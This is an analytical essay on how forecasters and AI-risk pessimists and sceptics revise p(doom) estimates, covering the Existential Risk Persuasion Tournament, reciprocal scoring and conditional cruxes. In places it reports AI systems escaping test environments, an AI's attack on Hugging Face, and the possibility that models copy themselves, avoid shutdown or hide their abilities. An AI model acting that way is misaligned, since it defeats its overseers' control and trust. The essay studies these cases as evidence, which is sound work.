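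They can't ignore the good behaviour, though, because they should expect it 97% of the time. After ten independent tests without misbehaviour, their estimate should have fallen to about 40%. A pessimist can reply that the results aren't independent, because the same training produced all of them, and that models may behave differently once they are powerful enough to win. People can then disagree about how much reassurance the results should give, but the pessimist has to accept that they give some. No rational person can follow the policy that Carlsmith recalls hearing from a worried researcher in 2018, who said he would let observations make him more worried but would let only theoretical arguments reassure him.

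Defenders of the pessimists also say that the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides. In one forum debate, a participant argued that a theory is testable only relative to a rival. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will be fine" predict the same observations until powerful AI arrives, neither is more falsifiable than the other. This participant found the complaint especially galling because sceptics used to deny that such AI was coming at all. Another participant replied that the theories aren't symmetrical, because waiting can never refute a prediction that something will happen one day. That is true if a prediction of doom has no deadline, but if it has one, each year without catastrophe counts slightly against it, as in the table of falling estimates.

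So the charge is fair against pessimists who collect examples of misbehaviour and won't say how much good behaviour should reassure them, but not against those who give deadlines and say in advance which results would lower their estimates.

### The same question for sceptics

In the same essay, Barnett and colleagues find it reassuring that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and that the millions of people who use AI every day rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. If these observations lower the estimated risk, evidence that developers are losing control of their models must raise it. Such evidence appeared in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that they could not reliably keep their models inside closed test environments. One of the best-known incidents was an attack by OpenAI's AI on the AI company Hugging Face.

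Sceptics can reasonably reply that the essay predicted a period in which AIs could resist control in some situations but not others, and people would notice and correct the problems. Incidents that developers fix before anyone suffers great harm fit that prediction. But if a sceptic is reassured by good behaviour, and also by bad behaviour because it helps developers learn, then no behaviour counts against the sceptic's view either. Sceptics should say what would count against it, such as incidents that become more serious after each round of fixes.

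Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it went on to achieve at the Mathematical Olympiad. When an event that someone gave a 2.3% chance happens, their p(doom) can rationally rise by a factor of up to 43. As with explosive growth, the rise should have been large for sceptics who were relying on slow progress and small for those who expected powerful AI to be safe.

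Superforecasters have become somewhat more worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people was 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, higher than in earlier rounds. If they were reacting to the same surprise, their shared increase is little more evidence of the upward drift that Carlsmith warned about than one forecaster's increase would be. For example, if a rational sceptic has a 20% chance of seeing evidence that multiplies their estimate by five, a hundred sceptics who read the same news may also have a 20% chance of all moving together.

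### A fivefold rise with its parts shown

Most published revisions consist of two numbers and a few remarks. One forum writer did much better by showing how they calculated both of their estimates. In 2025, after debating the podcaster Liron Shapira, they published a p(doom) of 3.38%, and just over a year later they raised it to 17.42%. They don't define doom exactly, but they compare their figure with forecasts for 2050. In both posts, they list claims that would each defeat the case for doom if true, such as that advanced AI isn't coming soon or that people could stop a rogue AI, and multiply the probabilities that the claims are false.

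This calculation gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026, a modest change. In 2025 the writer had then cut the result to less than a tenth because of several general reasons for doubt. In 2026 they decided that this was a mistake, and instead took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% on their own 42.2%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2% = 17.4%

If they had applied the new method to the old 37.5%, they would have got about 15.5%. So about 12 points of the 14-point rise came from the change of method, and only 2 from new views about AI.

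The martingale property is of little use for judging the 12 points, because it describes how a person responds to evidence, not how they correct their own reasoning. But a motive can easily affect a choice of method without being noticed. In 2025, one of the writer's adjustments gave the superforecasters 80% of the weight. The writer now gives them 60%, and admits that this figure is largely arbitrary. With a weight of 80%, the new estimate would have been about 9%. The writer also dropped two other reasons for doubt, and both decisions raised the estimate. The writer gives respectable grounds for all three choices, but by Kunda's account a motivated reasoner would also find such grounds.

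One of the reasons the writer dropped was that people inside AI companies and governments had not seemed alarmed. The writer now thinks officials could have been silent because they didn't see the danger or were too timid to speak, and adds that many insiders have since spoken up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help control the pace of progress. If such warnings are evidence of danger, the earlier silence must have been at least weak evidence of safety, so the writer was right to give it some weight in 2025.

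The writer's revisions went in both directions. The incidents of 2026 made the writer more optimistic that people would notice and stop a rogue AI, because they had been visible and limited and had drawn a strong reaction. The same incidents made the writer less hopeful that greater intelligence brings moral goodness. Someone who merely wanted a higher risk estimate could have left out the first effect, so including it is mild evidence of good faith. Readers can see this evidence only because the writer published the steps in the reasoning.

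### Dates and dangers

The best-documented revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters with good records. They generally moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and towards later ones in 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. It also shows revisions by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Both expect AI to be dangerous, yet in 2025 both moved their dates later, before moving them earlier again in 2026. The 2025 change made their best-known scenario look less likely, and people who cared only about being proved right would have been slow to make it.

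Their later revisions are unusually easy to follow. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced a large shift. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues now all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

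The main reason for the shift was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When something that unlikely happens, a rational person can multiply another probability by as much as 25, so a shift of this size can be rational.

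Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the shift but thinks much of it was overdue. OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing their fast internal progress, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. If he is right, the 4% reflects how little the model took into account rather than how surprised its users should have been, and those users failed to update when they could already predict the direction. However, they erred by expecting powerful AI too late, the opposite of the error accusers would predict from people with a motive to sound the alarm. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now updated too far, and puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

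Some movement in these forecasts is noise. A forecaster who commented under *Q1 2026 timelines update* compared his dates with Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, then rechecked his own numbers and corrected himself, noting that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

Median dates are also poorly suited to a drift test, because the martingale property applies to probabilities and averages, not medians. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a certain kind of AI will arrive. Their median date is always about six and a half years away, so each year without it makes the date a year later. They could foresee all of these revisions and still be rational. Augenblick and Rabin show that even revisions to an average date can't be called too erratic to be rational unless one also knows how widely the person's guesses were spread. A drift test needs the probability that the AI will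 arrive by a fixed year.

People can also change their p(doom) because they revise when they expect advanced AI to arrive, even if they think it is just as dangerous as before. Suppose someone thinks that AI able to replace human researchers, if it arrives before 2030, has a 20% chance of causing human extinction by 2035, and they ignore all other risks. If they raise their estimate of the chance that it arrives before 2030 from 50% to 80%, their p(doom) for 2035 rises from 10% to 16%.

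The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids some of these problems because it asked the same people the same question twice. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, participants gave probabilities for how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of individual ratings rose by more than one point, 11% fell by more than one point, and the rest changed by a point or less.

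Because participants gave a probability for every level, researchers could run a version of Augenblick and Rabin's test on their answers. But all the participants lived through the same nine months of news, so even a clear result might reflect one surprising period instead of a lasting bias. The test would also cover the size of AI's effects rather than their danger. For example, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance the most, but 70% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

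## What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found

In a persuasion tournament, forecasters who disagree exchange reasons and then forecast again, so the organisers know which opposing arguments the forecasters have read. Observers rarely know this when people revise a p(doom) in their own time. The largest such tournament on threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

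The tournament began with 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (some summaries swap these numbers). Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate change and 15 on long-run risks in general. The experts were not representative of their professions. About 42% of them had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

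Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to deal with each other's arguments, and asked for revisions again. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and made its final changes. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, and produced more than five million words.

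Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

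The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Accuracy was harder to reward because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to pay the forecasters.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. Participants scored higher the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts.

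Reciprocal scoring is based on the idea that if other forecasters are trying to get the right answer and have seen the same evidence, the best guess about their answer will be close to the best guess about the truth. Someone who wants the bonus then has a reason to think hard about the question itself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions whose outcomes they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a standard rule that rewards accuracy about real events. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group that expected neither kind of score.

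Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, even when the others are wrong. Anyone who predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal would have had a perfect reciprocal score on that question, although AI went on to win it. The problem is worse for AI risk than for an unfamiliar question because both camps' views are well known, so a participant can recall roughly what each side says without working out how dangerous AI is.

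The score also doesn't depend on the participant's own forecast. A pessimist who privately thinks the risk is 2% can announce 30% and still collect the bonus by predicting everyone else's answers accurately, as can a sceptic who privately thinks it is 20% but announces 0.1%. Prior and colleagues tied survey respondents' pay to the answers that might be biased, but the tournament didn't, at least for the long-run risks that people argue about most.

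### How far apart the groups were

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The "experts" on each risk are only those who specialise in it, so the 3% for extinction caused by AI comes from the AI experts, not all 80 experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
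| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The 6% and 1% forecasts are for extinction from any cause, though people sometimes quote them as the forecasts for AI, as Karger does once in the interview.

The AI experts' 12% estimate for a catastrophe also depends heavily on who the experts were. The institute's 2026 panel, made up of different experts, put the same outcome at 5%, even though AI had by then advanced much faster than most people expected in 2022.

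Superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. They would be unlikely to do this if they wanted to dismiss the danger.

The two groups also expected broadly similar technology. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They differed much more about the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3%. In their written arguments, the worried participants expected that AI would progress faster, that it would be harder to get AI to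 share human values, and that people would keep using powerful systems despite the dangers. The others expected progress to slow, or regulators to keep risky systems out of use. Many also thought it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everybody. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand people, twice the tournament's cutoff for extinction.

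After the tournament, the organisers asked for conditional forecasts, which help show how much of the gap came from different expectations about technology. The median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225% among the 78 superforecasters who answered and 2% among the 21 AI experts, a ninefold difference. Assuming that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 6%. Assuming that world output would grow by 15% in a single year by 2070, they put it at 1% and 3%. If the groups had disagreed only about what AI would achieve, these assumptions should have closed the gap. They narrowed it to sixfold and threefold respectively, although these ratios are imprecise because few experts answered and the figures are round.

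The conditional forecasts also commit forecasters to updating in a particular way. A superforecaster who said 0.225% in 2022, and 1% if such AI arrives by 2070, should move towards 1% as its arrival by then becomes more likely. A critic can check whether they have done so without knowing their motives.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. On the shorter-run questions, the organisers couldn't measure whether the groups had converged, because they had spread participants over so many topics that each question got too few answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he considers this a flaw in the project.

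### People who fear one danger tend to fear the others

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A critic could cite this as a sign of motivated reasoning, since the evidence about nuclear arsenals has little to do with the evidence about AI. On this view, perhaps people who are alarmed by both enjoy raising alarms, and people who are calm about both need to feel safe.

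But the risks share some causes. AI might help someone make a deadly virus, and a war between great powers might lead governments to rush AI development. A single assumption can also affect a person's estimates of every risk. Somebody who thinks governments usually respond well to danger should give lower estimates for all of them, and Karger suggests that participants may have differed in how fragile they thought the world was. Or people may simply turn a vague sense of "very unlikely" into different numbers. If one person writes 1% for it and another writes 0.1%, the first will seem ten times as worried about every risk.

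The forecasts for asteroids and other natural causes help distinguish between these explanations. Karger had thought that experts might give higher figures for every risk, but the two groups gave nearly the same tiny probability for natural causes. Experts were therefore not inflating all small probabilities, whether out of alarmism or carelessness with percentages. This doesn't rule out motivated reasoning about AI, because the historical record limits what anyone can plausibly say about asteroids. According to Kunda, motives have the most influence where people can make a reasonable case for very different answers.

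The correlation does count against some narrower accusations, such as that pessimists exaggerated AI risk to make AI companies look important, or that sceptics played it down because they owned shares in those companies. Neither motive would give forecasters a reason to skew their forecasts about nuclear war in the same direction.

### Who was best at predicting other people's views

Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12% for all AI experts. The tournament had only 32 AI experts, so the 3% figure probably comes from a handful of people.

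Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everybody else was. One would expect this of people who want a conclusion to be true and mostly listen to others who share it. If high estimates went with a poor grasp of what other informed people think, that would be a reason to trust those estimates less.

The scoring method could produce much of the same result. Suppose everyone assumes that other people agree with them, and scores fall with each percentage point of error. A sceptic who puts the probability of extinction at 0.01% misses the superforecasters' median by 0.37 points and the AI experts' by 3 points. A pessimist who puts it at 30% misses by 29.6 and 27 points. They have made the same mistake, but the sceptic scores far better because both medians are close to zero.

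Superforecasters predicted experts' views about as well as the experts did, and their better scores came from predicting other superforecasters' views. Many superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts together for years, which gave them an advantage that doesn't require knowing more about AI.

Karger and colleagues also report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A motivated forecaster might well do this to avoid forecasts that could soon embarrass them. But most pessimists think the danger will come from systems much more capable than today's, so a sincere pessimist would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run. Sceptics who say that extinction by 2100 is almost impossible also run no greater risk of embarrassment than pessimists do.

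### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on four tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

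| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four results are far from independent, since they all reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one. The true figure might not be much higher than the three or four to one that a single result provides. The experts did not foresee this improvement either. They gave the gold medal a probability of 8.6%, close to the under 8% that Christiano gave in his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

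This is mild evidence against the claim that people who worry about AI exaggerate its progress to make their case. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, but they too underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters' larger error fits a wish to believe that AI was mostly hype, but it also fits an honest rule of thumb that excitement about AI ends in disappointment. One superforecaster in the tournament, who expected faster progress than most, recalled that many of the others saw recent advances as another round of hype. That was a reasonable starting point after some 75 years of exaggerated promises about AI, but he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

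Experts made larger errors than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had also expected faster progress than superforecasters in AI, where the experts' forecasts were closer to the truth. Part of their success on AI may therefore come from a general tendency of experts to expect fast progress in their own field.

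Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, where such predictions tend to be accurate.

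The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were also all close to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the better forecasters sided with either the sceptics or the pessimists.

The result is weaker evidence about motives. If high or low estimates came from a general habit of wishful or fearful thinking, that habit should also have made people less accurate on the short-run questions, and there was no sign that it did. But people can reason well about the price of hydrogen and still reason badly about a question that touches their identity. The test was also not very sensitive. With 169 participants at most, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill.

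### Whether forecasting skill carries over to extinction

The case for trusting superforecasters rests on their record in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which mostly asked about politics and economics up to two years ahead. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence about how to forecast comes from questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%. A forecast of 0.38% for an unprecedented event in 2100 involves a different subject, a much longer time horizon and a much lower probability. Big Think also says it is unclear whether Tetlock's findings about experts in geopolitics and intelligence apply to fields such as biology and AI.

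Tiny probabilities are hard to estimate, which is a serious problem in itself and could explain some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and about one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples of likely and unlikely events. One of the institute's employees, replying to readers of the announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be far larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

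The background notes for the AI questions might also have influenced people. They listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the notes' estimates of 5 or 10% as the extreme position and did not want to exceed them. If so, the tournament understated how worried some pessimists were. Sceptics can reply that the same notes might have led people who would otherwise have said much less to raise their estimates towards 5%.

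Expertise in AI does not obviously make someone better at forecasting extinction either. Whether AI kills everyone depends partly on how governments react and whether people can fight back, and superforecasters have a better record of predicting such things than computer scientists do. Clancy treats the tournament as the best available source on biological catastrophes, but stresses that its forecasts may be wrong and that superforecasters and domain experts disagree substantially.

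### Why so few minds changed

Each group hardly moved, in effect giving the other's judgement almost no weight, although the AI experts had studied the subject and the superforecasters had a proven record of accuracy. If an AI expert at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% had each given the other's judgement as much weight as their own, averaging the two forecasts in log-odds, both would have moved to about 1.1%.

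Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. This is close to a diagnosis of motivated reasoning, and it applies to sceptics as much as to pessimists. But people also look for confirming evidence when they have no stake in the answer, and the tournament offers no way to tell such honest error from self-deception.

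Participants might also have changed their minds so little because they already knew the arguments and opinions they heard. Someone who has already taken an argument or another person's opinion into account should not update again when a teammate repeats it. The background notes told superforecasters at the start that several experts and surveys put the risk at around 5%, so they learned little when the experts on their team gave similar estimates. This explanation is more convincing for people who had followed the debate for years than for superforecasters who were new to the subject, at least one of whom did respond to a new argument. He had been unable to see how an AI could understand cause and effect. After a teammate pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, he came to think the problem might be solvable. He probably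 had other doubts that the team never discussed.

The organisers gave prizes for persuading others but paid nobody for being persuaded about a risk in 2100, where incentives mattered most. Participants also had some reason not to give way, since the organisers did not require anonymity after the first stage. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the draft and published versions of the tournament paper, quotes the published version's statement that this choice may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private. The order of the stages could have made this worse, because participants spent the second stage among people like themselves. One of them wondered afterwards whether strong team identities had made everyone more stubborn.

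Many participants also put in little effort by the time the two groups met. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end. One participant said that only about a third of his team joined the discussion. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent. The superforecaster who had tried to explain his faster timelines thought discussion added little after the first couple of weeks, and that 59 questions were far too many. He would rather have spent the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

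Low effort cannot fully explain why so few participants changed their minds. Few of the most active participants did either, and a later, smaller collaboration in which sceptics and worried experts held much closer discussions also produced little convergence.

Participants had many ordinary reasons to keep their estimates, so a participant's failure to update is only weak evidence of motivated reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of motivated participants and 80% of evidence-driven ones would have kept roughly the same estimate under these conditions. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and an observer who was 50% confident that a participant was motivated should become 54% confident after seeing no update. The shift is the same for a superforecaster who stayed at 0.38% and a pessimist who stayed at 22%.

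## Whether shared evidence or arguments would close the gap

Participants in the 2022 tournament might have changed their minds if they had talked for longer or faced better advocates for the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

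The organisers recruited eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven pessimists were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. They began their search for the pessimists with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

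Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours over eight weeks, and the median pessimist for 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of the sceptics attended sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which each summarised the other's view and they looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would on average change each group's estimates the most. Most of these questions were about events up to 2030.

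The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median pessimist's fell from 25% to 20%. Six pessimists lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the political reaction to GPT-4 as their reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

The groups stayed far apart even though they largely understood each other's arguments. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written. The sceptics didn't refuse to look at the evidence either, although the organisers paid participants by the hour. But someone can understand an argument and still have a motive for rejecting it.

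### Forecasts that commit people in advance

Participants also made conditional forecasts, probabilities stated in advance for the case that some other event happens. If U is the existential catastrophe and c is an answer of "yes" to a crux, a person's forecasts have to satisfy the coherence rule, which is the same rule that links a proxy bet to p(doom):

P(U) = P(U | c) × P(c) + P(U | not c) × P(not c)

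For example, a pessimist with the pseudonym Yael put the catastrophe at 22.9%. One crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Yael thought this 31.5% likely and would then raise the estimate to 30.5%. The rule determines what Yael's estimate must be if no such conclusion comes:

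(22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%) / 0.685 = 19.4%

Suppose that 2030 ends without such a finding, and Yael moves to 25%, arguing that the models must be hiding their abilities. If Yael had always planned to answer 30.5% with a finding and 25% without one, the weighted average would have been 26.7%, so the original 22.9% was too low. Without the earlier forecasts, the argument might sound reasonable, and nobody could tell that Yael would have become more worried whatever happened.

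The same rule applies to sceptics. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1%, gives METR's finding a 20% chance and promises to move to 3% if it comes. If it doesn't come, they should move to 0.5%. If it does come and they still move to 0.5%, on the grounds that the evaluators caught the problem in time, then either result would have reassured them.

A single broken promise proves little, because other news before 2030 may justify a different estimate. Several broken promises that all favour one side would be much harder to excuse. The rule also can't detect a bias that was present in all of a person's forecasts from the start.

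The project used a weaker version of this test. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for their forecast if the crux happened and calculated their forecast if it didn't, so participants never had to say how much the second outcome would reassure them. The calculation can still expose some contradictions. If someone's current forecast is 5%, and they think a crux is 50% likely and would move them to 20%, their forecast if it doesn't happen would have to be −10%. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent.

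Some coherent forecasts were unstable too. One crux was whether AI would kill people in two separate incidents by 2030, with more deaths in the second. Pessimists' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe after such incidents was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the crux and 17% when they spent about an hour. The 17% was lower than their estimate for the case where the incidents never happened. After a real disaster, a pessimist could therefore cite one of these answers to justify either raising or lowering their forecast.

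### One point out of twenty

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the most promising into questions for quick forecasts, and chose four for longer work. They then calculated how much each question could be expected to narrow or widen the gap within each of the 121 possible sceptic-pessimist pairs.

The question about METR was expected to reduce disagreement the most. The median pair on it, Yael and Blake, a sceptic whose estimate was 0.20%, were 22.7 points apart. That gap would grow to 30.3 points if METR reports the dangerous abilities, because Yael's estimate would rise far more than Blake's, and shrink to 19.2 points if it doesn't. Yael thought the finding 31.5% likely and Blake 15%, which combine to about 22%. At that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before.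 Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction slightly higher, at 1.2 points, or about 5%.

Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% is right and falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. It stays the same in the first case because, by the martingale property, Yael can't expect the answer to change Yael's own estimate on average. Two people who respond perfectly to the evidence should therefore expect to disagree almost as much in 2030 as in 2023, so their continued disagreement wouldn't show that either is engaging in motivated reasoning.

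Measuring the gap in percentage points understates how much the sceptics would update. The METR finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that closes less than one percentage point of the gap.

Neither group's median estimate would change depending on whether US economic growth averages 4% a year up to 2030, whether the government requires testing of AI systems before release or whether AI becomes a partisan issue, though all three are popular subjects of argument. Growth of more than 15% in world output in a single year before 2070 would matter more, but participants disagreed about the direction. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight less worried and four neither. Six pessimists were among the eight who would become less worried, mostly because such growth would suggest that people could control very powerful AI. Bets on explosive growth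 are therefore an even poorer guide to p(doom) than their odds suggest, since bettors may disagree about whether such growth would be bad news.

### What had happened by the end of 2026

None of the cruxes had reached its deadline by December 2026, since nearly all of them run until 2030, but a few could be answered "yes" early. One asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, and by any ordinary reading it has, since AI solved a Millennium Problem in 2026. The median sceptic had thought this 20% likely and the median pessimist only 10%, but neither group had expected it to make them much more worried. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't, while the pessimists' was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't. A participant who now cites AI's success in mathematics as a reason to be much more alarmed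 would need to explain what has changed since 2023.

Another crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The attack by OpenAI's AI on Hugging Face seems to qualify as that kind of behaviour, but people could argue about whether stopping a test counts as disabling the system. The incident is also relevant to the METR question but doesn't settle it, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities. Participants can use such gaps in the wording to avoid updating, so future projects should name a judge for each question.

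The sceptics' most informative crux was whether the tournament's superforecasters would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. They seem far from that estimate. In the institute's mid-2026 survey, a somewhat different group of superforecasters gave a median of 2.4% for a milder outcome, AI killing at least a tenth of humanity.

There is already some evidence that participants don't change their estimates as they say they will. Pessimists often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet when politicians and the public began to take AI risk seriously in the spring of 2023, three of them lowered their estimates for that reason, one from 60% to 30%, an inconsistency that Rosenberg and colleagues point out. These pessimists gave reassuring news more weight than they had said they would, which is the opposite of what one would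 expect from people who want to be proved right. Checking the participants' other predictions about their own estimates would require asking the same 22 people again after each crux is settled.

### Different worldviews

The groups disagreed much less when the organisers asked about milder outcomes and later dates. The broader set of harms from AI in the table includes extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10.

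| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median pessimist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 170 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
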